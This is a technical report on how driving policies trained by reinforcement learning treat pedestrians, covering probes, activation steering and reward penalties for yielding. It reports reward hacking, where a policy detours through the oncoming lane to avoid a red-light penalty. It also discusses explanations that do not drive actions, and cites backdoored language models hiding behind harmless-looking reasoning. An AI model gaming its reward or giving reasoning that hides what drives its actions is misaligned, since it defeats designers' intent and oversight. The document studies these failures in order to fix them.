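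Tests can't prove that a policy follows a principle, but they can rule out particular alternatives. The permeable-wall test ruled out the idea that the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall, though Langosco and colleagues allow that other goals might also fit its behaviour. If a car doesn't yield at empty crosswalks, and yields to pedestrians equally well when the crosswalk lines are removed, the lines are not what makes it yield. A buyer or regulator can act on that result without knowing everything else about the policy.

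Human driving tests also cover a limited set of situations, but an examiner can learn a lot from a short one because people share so much background knowledge. An examiner needn't check whether a learner would still stop for a pedestrian with a large suitcase. It is reasonable to check this for a class-blind policy, because the suitcase might make the pedestrian look like a small vehicle.

The objection is strongest for features that never varied in training, since the policy could not learn that they don't matter. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of such features cause goal misgeneralisation when they change. They designed many of their own examples to fail, so those examples are little evidence of how common the problem is.

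Driving simulators suit this measurement because their designers chose everything in them and can list what stayed the same. In Tartu, for example, every pedestrian was a small square, none of them reacted to cars, and the policy always observed nearby objects without error. Researchers could pick some of these constants at random, change them one at a time, and count how many affect yielding. If two out of 40 did, they could estimate that roughly 5% of the untested constants would too.

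## What probes of the network can show

The Tartu policy drove past 61% of waiting pedestrians, and tests of its driving can't show whether the network registered them. A network registers a pedestrian if its internal numbers change in some consistent way when the pedestrian is there. A policy that doesn't register pedestrians may need a larger network, longer training or better input, while one that registers them and still drives on probably needs a different reward.

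*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. Some failed to detect a pedestrian within 20 metres, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show where in the model the failure arose.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examined six such models using CARLA images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. The study tested whether a simple classifier could tell the images apart from the models' internal activations. The classifier could detect the presence of a person or object through most of the network, but the direction an object faced was much harder to detect. Some models gave wrong answers even though the information was there, which the paper calls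 cognitive failure. It uses the term perceptual failure for cases where the classifier can't find the information.

### Removing one road user at a time

Gigaflow's policy network chooses actions, and its value network estimates future reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured which road users affected each network in two recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset. They removed one road user at a time and compared each network's outputs with and without it.

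For the policy network, they measured mutual information, which here means how much the road user's presence reveals about the car's next action. The policy gives a probability to each of 12 actions. Let p be those probabilities with the road user present and q the probabilities without it. If both cases count equally, the mutual information is

H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the action is. The result is 0 bits if the road user makes no difference, and 1 bit if the policy never chooses the same action in both cases. Suppose the car can only brake or not brake. A pedestrian who raises the probability of braking from 10% to 90% then scores about 0.53 bits, while one who raises it from 10% to 12% scores less than 0.001.

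Mutual information doesn't show whether a pedestrian makes the car brake or speed up and pass in front. Both responses can produce equally high scores, so a crosswalk version of the test should also report the probability of braking.

The team measured how much each road user's presence lowered the value network's estimate. The two networks sometimes responded to different road users. For example, a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light lowers the estimated value for a driver in the queue, but it may not change the driver's action if no action would help.

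In the earlier worked example, a pedestrian at the kerb should likewise lower the value estimate without always changing the action. A full-weight Tartu driver loses about 2.2 points in a collision and 0.13 points by waiting four seconds. If driving on leads to contact 3% of the time, the pedestrian lowers the expected reward by about 0.07 points, which is still better than waiting, so the car should drive on. Above a 6% risk, the car should wait, and the fall in value should level off at about 0.13 points.

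This helps explain the failures to stop. If removing a waiting pedestrian raises the value estimate but leaves the action unchanged, the network detected the person and the reward probably favoured driving on. If neither output changes, the network may not have detected the person, or it may have learned that people standing there rarely step out.

Removing people one at a time can miss the effect of a group. Gigaflow's networks convert each road user into a list of numbers and keep only the largest number in each position across all road users. If two people stand side by side, removing one may change little because the other supplies nearly the same numbers, so researchers should also remove both together.

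### Mapping where the value network expects trouble

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated car at every possible location on a stretch of road, pointed it along the nearest lane, and recorded the value estimate at different speeds. The estimate was lower when the car took a sharp corner faster. For a stationary car near another vehicle moving at 36 km/h, the danger zone was in front of that vehicle. As the car's speed rose, the zone shifted behind the vehicle, where the car would run into it.

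For a pedestrian version, researchers could put a person on a crosswalk in the car's lane, map the value estimate on the approach, and subtract a map of the same road without the person. A Tartu car needs at least 8 metres to stop from 8 m/s and 18 metres from 12 m/s. If the value estimate reflects the risk of hitting the person, the area of low value should grow with speed roughly as the stopping distance does. A second map with the person at the kerb would show how much risk the network assigns to someone only waiting.

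The map could also help to settle whether the Tartu collision penalty covers pedestrians. If it does, the value should be about 2 points lower where a full-weight car can neither stop nor swerve in time, and if it doesn't, the value should barely drop there. The team can check the penalty more easily in its simulator, but the map would be useful to someone who has the trained network without the training code.

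A value map shows the expected loss to the car, which may differ greatly from the danger to the pedestrian. If the penalty doesn't cover a pedestrian, the map could show no danger just before the car hits them.

### Reading a pedestrian from the activations

A linear probe looks for information in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it runs. Researchers freeze the network, run it on many labelled scenes and train a simple classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations. The classifier computes

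probability = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Tartu's Transformer uses lists of 128 numbers, so a probe on one of them has only 129 numbers to learn.

Because Tartu's pedestrians follow fixed paths, the simulator can supply the probe's labels by marking every moment when a pedestrian will enter the car's lane within three seconds. Researchers should test the probe at crosswalks left out of its training data. Splitting individual moments at random between training and testing would make the test too easy, because moments a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

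Control tasks separate information in the network from a probe's ability to memorise arbitrary labels, as *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. For example, researchers could label each crosswalk by tossing a coin and train a second probe to predict the labels. If that probe does well at new moments from the same crosswalks, the activations identify individual crosswalks, and the original probe might have learned which crosswalks tend to have pedestrians.

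A pedestrian's presence is fairly easy to probe for, since the Tartu policy receives each pedestrian's position, size and speed as input. A probe for whether a pedestrian is about to cross is more informative, but it can't detect information that the network never received, such as how long a person has been standing at the kerb.

A probe for "the pedestrian has priority" needs especially varied scenes. If every pedestrian with priority in the training scenes is at a crosswalk, the probe may only detect crosswalks. Researchers could add scenes of pedestrians crossing mid-block and of pedestrians waiting at a signalled crosswalk while the car has a green light.

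The closest published study to a probe of a self-play driver looks at vehicles rather than pedestrians. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed a policy trained by reinforcement learning, another trained to imitate recorded driving, and a traffic forecasting model. They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained probes on the raw input, because a probe of the network can succeed by using information that was already in the input.

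The probes did better on the networks' activations than on the raw input, mainly for simple movements such as driving straight. This gain was at first larger for the reinforcement learning policy than for the imitation policy. By 10,000 training scenes the difference in gain had narrowed substantially, although the reinforcement learning policy had much lower collision and off-road rates. Jeon and colleagues found that this policy gradually put more emphasis on its own plan. A probe score for other road users is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a policy drives. But the study also found that in near-collisions the networks often failed to predict the other vehicle's movement in time.

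Probes can also provide evidence against a theory of how a policy works. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and tested whether it plans by storing a list of its future moves. Probes for those moves performed poorly, so the paper rejected that explanation. However, when a linear probe performs poorly, the network may still store the information in a more complicated form.

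### Changing the activations

A probe can accurately detect information that has no effect on the car. In Tartu's other policy, Deep Sets, the last layer before the outputs has 256 numbers. The policy chooses among 7 levels of acceleration and 13 steering angles, and it also estimates value. If it scores acceleration and steering separately, it has 21 outputs, each a weighted sum of the 256 numbers. Many changes to the 256 numbers therefore leave all 21 outputs the same. If a pedestrian's presence caused only such a change, a probe could detect it even though the car's current action would stay the same. Later actions might still differ, because this policy has a memory.

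Researchers can test whether the policy uses the information a probe detects by changing that information. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it changes the probe's output from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". The researchers then run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare the probability of braking with its original value. They should also make equally large changes in random directions, since any big enough disturbance may alter the driving.

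Jeon and colleagues used this method to correct wrong predictions about other vehicles. The car's planned path, which they read with another probe, then became safer. This is evidence that the predictions influence the plan, but letting the altered network drive would be a stronger test.

*Words in Motion* (2024) applied a similar method to networks that forecast traffic. It derived vectors from opposing features of motion and added them to the networks' activations, which changed the speed, acceleration and direction of the forecast motion. The paper's examples show that such networks can be steered, but unlike a driving policy's actions, their forecasts don't affect the traffic they see next.

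Sparse autoencoders can use unlabeled data to suggest directions to test. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), they break a network's activations into a few active features from a dictionary that has more features than the layer has dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used them on a planner with a single front camera and recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. But altering some of the features that responded to changes in the image had no clear effect on braking. The tests were also open-loop, so the planner's output did not affect what it observed next.

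*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) uses a driving model's own planner as the probe instead of training a separate one. At each of 33 stages, it extracts the internal numbers that the model eventually passes to the planner, and runs the planner on them. This shows what the planner can produce from them at each stage, whereas an ordinary probe might find information in a form that the planner can't use.

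### When the probe works but braking doesn't change

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect pedestrians from the Tartu Transformer's activations. The probe is right 97% of the time at new crosswalks, while one trained on coin-toss labels does no better than chance. The researchers then alter the activations in the 25 scenes where the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian, until the probe reads "no pedestrian", and the car still stops in 24.

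The network clearly represents the pedestrian, but the direction that the probe found has little effect on braking. The pedestrian could still have a large effect, because the network may represent the pedestrian in several ways at once, and the probe can give the right answer by using only one of them.

| Further result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The car also stops after researchers remove the pedestrian from the input | The crosswalk or road layout causes the stop |
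| The car drives on after they remove the pedestrian from the input | The pedestrian causes the stop through activations that the alteration missed |
| Altering the direction changes the value estimate but not the braking | The direction mainly helps to estimate future reward |

The last result is plausible because Tartu's policy and value outputs come from the same network. A feature can develop there because it helps to predict reward, even if the policy doesn't use it. Gigaflow's policy and value networks share no parameters, so a probe of its policy network avoids this problem.

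The method may also have failed. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes such a case in a language model. Six standard methods failed to change the model's planned rhyme, although one of them could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, so it worked on some kinds of information. A different method, which split the activations into sparse features, did reveal the rhyme planning. The reward penalises running red lights, so the Tartu researchers could run a similar check by altering the direction for a red light. If that doesn't change braking either, the result for pedestrians means little.

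Changing the collision weight would help researchers study the opposite case, in which the car registers a pedestrian but drives on. The Transformer uses its reward weights early, to modify the numbers that represent each object. A low collision weight could therefore make pedestrians harder for a probe to detect in the activations, or it could change only the action. Researchers could train one probe on drivers with many different weights and compare its accuracy at high and low collision weights.

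### Do driving models act on the reasons they give?

Some newer driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. Reading these explanations seems easier than probing the network, but they may not show what the policy responds to. An explanation may describe the action without having caused it, just as a probe may detect information that the car doesn't use.

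Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their explanations while keeping the images the same. One edit rewrote the decision, another negated it, and a third deleted the text. For example, an explanation about stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk became a statement that the path was clear. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

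The table shows results for three of the models on the same recorded scenes. It also shows how often the planned path ended on the side named in the explanation. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the camera.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Text deleted | Path matched stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 1% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
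| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 3% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 18% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the decision in its text, but negating that decision barely changed the path. The text and path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content of its explanations, yet the direction stated in them predicted its path no better than chance. The accuracy of a model's explanation therefore doesn't show how much the explanation influences its driving.

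The direction test may be too strict for the Alpamayo models, because their explanations can describe a small nudge around an obstacle. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right may still end up to the left of where it started.

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object given as the reason in each model's explanation and ran the model again. The new explanations never described the removed object as present, but the new paths did not always match the new explanations. So a model could stop mentioning a pedestrian who is no longer there and still produce a path that doesn't match its explanation.

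*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to improve the match through training, using a learned critic that rewards agreement between what the model observes, writes and does. The paper reports more consistent reasoning and more robust driving in unfamiliar situations. However, a model could earn this reward by writing explanations that fit actions it would have taken anyway, so the editing tests would still be necessary.

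*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car drives, whether its actions match its written reasoning. This check has a similar limit. The paper cites evidence that language models with a hidden backdoor can act on it while writing harmless-looking reasoning. The check can catch a car that fails to stop when its written reasoning calls for stopping, but a car that stops would pass even if the written reason were wrong.

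### Why the network learned the feature

If altering the "about to cross" direction changes the braking in nearly every scene, the network uses something closely related to pedestrians about to cross. Researchers still wouldn't know why it learned to do so, because the same direction could have formed either because hitting pedestrians lowered the reward in training or because caution around vehicles carried over to pedestrians.

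To separate these explanations, researchers would have to retrain the policy with a different reward. They could train one version with a collision penalty that definitely covers pedestrians and another with a penalty that excludes them, repeating each several times to allow for chance. If a direction for pedestrians appears in both versions and affects braking equally, the policy probably extended its caution around vehicles to pedestrians. If the direction affects braking only when the penalty covers pedestrians, the penalty is the more likely cause.

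## Adding explicit incentives to yield

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross, but they have not written out the penalty or trained a policy with it. Its exact definition matters because training will teach the policy to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, which may differ from what its designers meant to discourage.

### Writing the penalty out

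A simple version subtracts a fixed amount, Y, when the front of the car enters a crosswalk while the car owes somebody priority:

reward = −Y if the car enters the crosswalk while W = 1, and 0 otherwise.

W is 1 when at least one person meets a set of conditions, which the designer has to choose.

| Part of the rule | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Anyone on the crosswalk, or within 1 m of it at the kerb and intending to cross |
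| When the duty begins | When the person first meets that condition, if the car can still stop comfortably |
| Where it applies | The full width of the road, including the oncoming lane |
| When the duty ends | When the person is 1 m clear of the car's lane, or has walked away |

A Tartu car needs 12 metres to stop from 8 m/s without a comfort penalty, and 27 metres from 12 m/s, so the duty to yield would begin only if the car was at least that far away.

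The simulator applies the penalty once per crossing because, if it applied one at every time step the car spent on the crosswalk, a car that failed to yield would lose less by driving across faster.

How large Y has to be depends on when the duty to yield ends. On a road with four lanes of 3.5 metres, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s clears the first lane in 2.5 seconds and reaches the far kerb in ten. In the earlier worked example, a car in the first lane loses about 0.08 points by waiting 2.5 seconds and 0.24 by waiting ten. A rule that makes the car wait until the road is empty needs a penalty nearly three times as large as one that lets it go once the pedestrian has cleared its lane. The stricter rule would also treat passing safely behind a pedestrian as a failure to yield.

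### How large the penalty should be

With the new term, the condition for waiting becomes

p[C(1 + 0.1v) + V] + Y > V(1 − γᵏ).

For a pedestrian who will stay at the kerb until the car has gone, p is close to zero, so Y alone has to exceed the reward lost by waiting. The table uses the worked example's assumptions, in which V is 0.38 and a four-second wait reduces the reward by 0.13.

| Y | Longest wait that is worthwhile | Share of people at the kerb who must want to cross for a four-second stop to pay |
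|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 seconds | A stop never pays |
| 0.15 | 4.9 seconds | 84% |
| 0.25 | 10.5 seconds | 51% |
| 0.5 | No limit | 25% |
| 1 | No limit | 13% |

A small penalty doesn't change the car's behavior if the wait is long. Once Y exceeds V, the car will wait any length of time, so a steady stream of pedestrians could hold it until the episode ends. The usable range of Y depends heavily on the discount factor. Gigaflow's discounting raises V to about 15, so designers could set Y at 1 or 2 without any risk of the car getting stuck this way.

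The last column matters because the policy can't observe what people intend. The simulator has this information, since it sets their paths, but the Tartu Transformer's input shows each person only as a small stationary object beside a crosswalk. If half of the people who appear this way want to cross, the expected penalty for driving past is half of Y. A large enough Y would therefore make the car stop for people who are waiting for a bus. A policy with memory might predict more accurately who wants to cross.

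Y could also vary between drivers, like the other weights in the Tartu reward. Researchers could then set Y to zero after training and measure how much less the drivers yield.

### How the definitions can fail

Suppose a designer ignores whether people intend to cross and counts everyone near the kerb. A person chatting beside the crosswalk would keep W at 1 indefinitely, and a car with a high Y would never move. A time limit that ends the duty to yield after, say, five seconds at a standstill would fix this. But the policy could learn to wait five seconds and then set off even if a slow pedestrian has only just stepped off the kerb.

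The simulated pedestrians can cause the same deadlock. If they wait for the road to clear while the car waits for them to cross, neither moves. Since Tartu's pedestrians ignore cars, a training run with this penalty would also need pedestrians who step out when a car stops for them.

The exemption for cars that can't stop in time rewards speed. If someone reaches the kerb when the car is 20 metres away, a car travelling at 8 m/s must yield but one travelling at 12 m/s is exempt, so a policy could learn to approach crosswalks fast. Calculating the stopping distance from the speed limit, instead of the car's actual speed, would remove this advantage.

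Finally, the car may go round the place where the penalty applies. This has already happened with one of Tartu's other rules.

### The red-light bypass

Tartu's simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car that touches the line while it is red loses up to 1 point. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by their Transformer policy in CARLA. In 18 of them (about 16%), the car moved into the oncoming lane, where the line did not reach, and entered the junction without a penalty. They call this reward hacking, the usual term for earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

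The lane terms should have discouraged the manoeuvre, but they did not close the gap. A full-weight driver loses about 0.25 points for every second it faces the wrong way, about as much as it loses during a ten-second wait at a light in the worked example. A detour of several seconds should therefore not have been worthwhile. Perhaps the simulator measured the car's angle against its original lane, or perhaps the policy gave later rewards more weight than the example assumes.

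In the other 84% of violations, the cars had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA still counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but Tartu's simulator penalises only contact with a red line, so the policy had learned a slightly different rule from the one in the test. A yield penalty could easily lead to the same mismatch if a benchmark defined "waiting" differently.

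To fix this, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that using the oncoming lane would no longer help. But this could wrongly penalise a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction when its light changes, or a car from a side road whose own light is green. To prevent that, the simulator would have to record which light applied to each car and what colour it was when the car entered.

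Wu and colleagues do something similar in TerraZero. Their simulator tracks each car as it enters and leaves a region around the stop line, and records a violation if the car's path crosses the line on red. But the same detour might still work if that region covers only the approach lane. They also count a goal as reached only if the car is travelling below 3 m/s, because otherwise it could collect the reward while driving straight through.

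A policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow had at most 0.04 red-light violations per kilometre on the CARLA benchmarks, compared with 2.2 to 3.7 for the Tartu Transformer. Yet Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow modelled its lights and penalties in much the same way, and they can't explain the difference.

### Checking a reward before training

Well before the current self-play systems, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks for such mistakes and applied them to 19 earlier publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning. The right-hand column below applies each check to the yield penalty.

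| Check | Applied to yielding |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Penalise going first; don't reward braking near crosswalks |
| Wrong order of preference | Waiting should score higher than driving past someone who has priority |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Calculate what collision risk the reward accepts in exchange for progress |
| Learnable loopholes | Compare the score of a detour with that of the same drive without it |
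| Missing attributes | List the people whom the car could delay or endanger |
| Redundant attributes | Hitting someone on a crosswalk triggers two penalties |
| Trial-and-error design | Don't tune Y on the crosswalks used for testing |
| Incomplete description | Publish Y, its conditions, the discount factor and what ends an episode |

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a policy towards good behaviour rather than measure the outcome the designer wants. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 publications, for example in rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. Such a reward can backfire when the car should leave the centre, for example to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A reward for slowing down near crosswalks would also be shaping, and a car could earn it by driving slowly past people without letting them cross. A penalty for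 going before a pedestrian is closer to measuring the outcome the law requires.

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. For the second, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crashing car the higher score. For the third, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

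The Tartu reward passes the second check at full weight but does poorly on the third. Like Knox and colleagues, the following calculation ignores discounting, and it leaves out the smaller reward terms. A driver that reaches four of its eight waypoints and then crashes at 8 m/s scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, less than the zero it would get for staying parked. Completing the route earns 2 points. If x is the chance of crashing, driving beats staying parked whenever

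2(1 − x) − 0.8x > 0,

which holds for any x below 71%. This doesn't mean that the trained policy should crash on most trips, because it still gains 2.8 points for each crash it avoids. It means that the reward is a poor basis for deciding whether the car is safe enough to drive at all.

Raising the collision penalty would correct the weight of collisions in the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest phasing the penalty in during training, as *MILER* does, so that the policy doesn't learn never to move. The same schedule would suit a penalty for failing to yield.

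Tuning a yield penalty by trial and error is a tempting mistake. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had trained a policy, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. A team that raised Y until its car stopped in all 64 Tartu scenes would have learned little about how the car behaves at other crosswalks.

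*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covered later work and identified no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks. It considers it impractical to check manually whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. As a first step towards automatic checks, it suggests software that generates critical scenarios. Such software might have found the oncoming-lane detour if it had counted entering the junction on red as a failure instead of relying on the reward's own definition of failure.

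### Limits and ranked rules

A designer can also limit how often the car fails to yield and let the training algorithm set the size of the penalty. For example, training could maximise the reward on the condition that the car fails to yield in at most 1% of crosswalk encounters. A common method raises Y while the failure rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. The designer then doesn't have to guess Y, whose right value depends heavily on the discount factor. But the designer still has to define W, and the definition can have all the same gaps. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can also meet it by yielding at 99 easy crosswalks and failing at the one with a poor view.

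A stricter method blocks the action itself, for instance by overriding the accelerator whenever the simulator indicates that a pedestrian intends to cross (W = 1). On a real road, the car would have to guess that intention, so the override could stop the car for bystanders or fail to activate when someone intends to cross.

Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, rank rules by importance. The car compares two plans on the most important rule where they differ and chooses the plan that violates it less. If avoiding collisions ranks above letting pedestrians go first, which ranks above progress, no amount of progress can justify passing a waiting pedestrian. In a summed reward with Y at 0.25, by contrast, reaching a single waypoint offsets the penalty.

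A strict ranking that puts collision risk first would keep the car parked, because almost any movement carries some chance of a collision. Designers can treat risks below some threshold as zero, but choosing the threshold is much the same judgement as choosing a weight.

Standard reinforcement learning optimizes a single score, so a designer who wants ranked rules usually approximates them with weights of very different sizes. The weights imply a ranking even if nobody intended one. In TerraZero, for example, the 5-point stop-line penalty is larger than the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s. If a yield penalty were also 5 points in the worked example, a full-weight driver would accept being hit from behind, a penalty of about 2.2 points, to avoid passing someone at the kerb.

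### Counting other people's delay

Another approach gives the car a share in other people's gains and losses. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology that Schwarting and colleagues applied to automated driving in 2019, expresses this share as an angle φ:

total = cos φ × (the car's own reward) + sin φ × (the other person's reward).

At 0° the car's score includes only its own reward, and at 45° it weighs its own reward and the other person's equally. This can encourage yielding without anyone having to define a crosswalk violation. The car slows down for people because delaying or endangering them lowers its own score. It would do the same for a person in a wheelchair or on a scooter, as long as the simulator gave that person a reward.

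The weakness is that weighing delays is not the same as giving pedestrians priority. Suppose stopping would delay the car by four seconds, while driving on would delay a pedestrian by two. If each second matters equally to both, a car at 45° should drive on, because that wastes less time overall. A car should stop only if its angle φ is above about 63° (tan φ > 2). With two pedestrians waiting, the threshold falls to 45°. Under traffic law, priority doesn't depend on these delays, and a single pedestrian has the same priority as a group.

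Sun and colleagues proposed a related courtesy term in 2018. It penalises a car according to how much worse off its behaviour leaves another driver than a chosen alternative would have. At a crosswalk, the penalty depends on that alternative. If it is an empty road, the car is penalised for every second the pedestrian waits, but if it is a car that drives on as usual, driving on adds no penalty.

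Either term requires a value for the pedestrian's time and safety. Tartu's pedestrians have no reward, so a designer would have to invent one. TerraZero's traffic model already gives pedestrians a reward, so it is a more natural place to try the idea.

### Learning to yield from human data

Some duties are hard to define. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. For behaviour like this, they suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving.

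Cornelisse and colleagues tested such a combination in their 2026 paper. They object to long lists of reward terms, such as Gigaflow's nine, as brittle and laborious to tune. Their own reward gives +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, in 200 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars. They then froze that model and trained a second policy through about 63 years of simulated self-play, penalizing it for departing from the frozen model's choices.

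Against replayed human traffic, the at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% for plain self-play to 0.7%. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises considerably, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%.

The policy also became less hurried, which is more relevant to yielding. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish an episode, compared with 3.8 seconds for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurry to discounting and say the human data partly corrects it. From watching videos, they report that the policy keeps a greater distance from other vehicles and yields at intersections.

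They did not count how often it yields to pedestrians. We may learn little about pedestrians from their collision rate either, because they define a collision as contact with "another vehicle", although their severity formula includes a typical mass for a pedestrian. The human data may also contain few encounters with pedestrians, since many of Waymo's recordings show the car driving without any meaningful interaction. If one recording in twenty included a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, 30 minutes of data would contain ten such encounters.

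*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger model that imitates human drivers as a reference for the driving policy. At every step, the reference scores how likely a human driver would be to choose the policy's action, and training also penalises differences between the two models' action probabilities. The method raised a standard realism score for simulated vehicles from 0.710 to 0.741. The reference scored 0.766, but the new policy is about fifty times smaller and runs ten times as fast.

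In a separate experiment, the policy also controlled pedestrians and cyclists, and their realism score rose from 0.648 to 0.729. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't capture crosswalk use. They don't report how often cars yield to pedestrians, so neither study shows that human data improves yielding.

The two methods could affect yielding differently because they measure the difference from human driving in opposite directions. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities a and b is

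D(a‖b) = Σ a ln(a/b).

Cornelisse and colleagues put the human model first in the divergence, and Chang and colleagues put the policy first. Suppose human drivers stop for a waiting pedestrian half of the time and the policy stops 1% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 with the human model first and 0.64 with the policy first. As the policy's stopping rate approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 0.69. Putting the human model first therefore penalises a policy more for dropping a common human behaviour altogether.

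Neither version pushes the policy to yield more often than the people in the data. If recorded drivers let half of waiting pedestrians cross, a policy that imitated them perfectly would do the same. A penalty for failing to yield can push the policy to yield more often than those drivers did.

Chang and colleagues found that once they had anchored the policy to human driving, they could remove the reward for reaching a goal, and realism rose slightly. Without that reward, a car loses much less by standing still. Its incentive to move comes instead from the anchor to human driving, and the recorded drivers sometimes stop.

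### The road user missing from the list

An explicit incentive to yield protects only the people its conditions cover. Knox and colleagues warn that if the reward leaves out an outcome, the policy earns the same reward whether or not that outcome occurs. A yield term for pedestrians at crosswalks leaves out people who cross elsewhere, and perhaps also a cyclist who has dismounted or a child on a scooter.

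A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much such an omission can matter. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The Board found that its design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

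The car's engineers had built separate components to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, rather than training a policy by reward. The crash also had other causes. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures. But a designer could just as easily build the same assumption about where pedestrians cross into the condition of a reward term.

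A yield term based on class labels would be especially vulnerable to this. If the simulator applies Y only to objects labelled "pedestrian", and the policy receives those labels, the policy can learn to drive cautiously only around those objects. A policy that doesn't receive class labels, like Tartu's, would probably also yield to other small, slow objects beside a crosswalk. This would help a wheelchair user but could also make the car stop for a bin.

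Adding more road users to the list helps with those users. Some researchers propose penalising side effects in general, so that designers don't have to foresee each one. Driving allows a simpler safeguard, because the worst outcome is the same for everyone the car might meet.

### A general penalty with specific duties

The safeguard is a collision penalty that applies to contact with any road user, whatever the simulator calls them. The specific duties then cover situations in which nobody gets hurt but somebody has priority:

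reward = progress and comfort terms − C(1 + 0.1v) × [contact with anyone] − Y × [entering a crosswalk while W = 1].

Each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first penalty gives the car an incentive to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle in the middle of a block, even if no specific duty covers her. The second gives it an incentive to stop for someone waiting safely at the kerb. A collision on a crosswalk would trigger both penalties. Knox and colleagues warn about this overlap, but it does little harm here if Y is small compared with the collision penalty.

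With the worked example's discount factor, Y could be about 0.25, which is enough to justify a ten-second wait and about a ninth of what a full-weight driver loses in a collision at 8 m/s. Y would have to be larger with Gigaflow's discount factor. Human data could cover the duties nobody has managed to define, such as yielding at a stop line, with the two penalties still in place.

Three training runs would show whether both parts are necessary: one with only the general penalty, one with only the yield penalty, and one with both. Researchers could then test each policy on people waiting at crosswalks and on people pushing bicycles across the road elsewhere. The policy trained with only the general penalty should avoid the people pushing bicycles but drive past many of those waiting at crosswalks. The policy trained with only the yield penalty should stop at crosswalks but may hit the people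 pushing bicycles. If the policy trained with both does no better at crosswalks than the one trained with only the general penalty, Y is probably too small or the definition of W has a gap.

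## What the driving case implies for other learned agents

The Tartu policy yielded to most walking pedestrians and drove past most waiting ones. Four conditions help explain the difference, and a designer can check them for any agent that learns from a reward.

| Condition | Pedestrian walking across the car's lane | Pedestrian waiting at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Harming the person lowers the agent's reward | Yes, if the collision penalty covers pedestrians | No, because the harm is a delay |
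| The situation occurred in training | Yes | Unclear |
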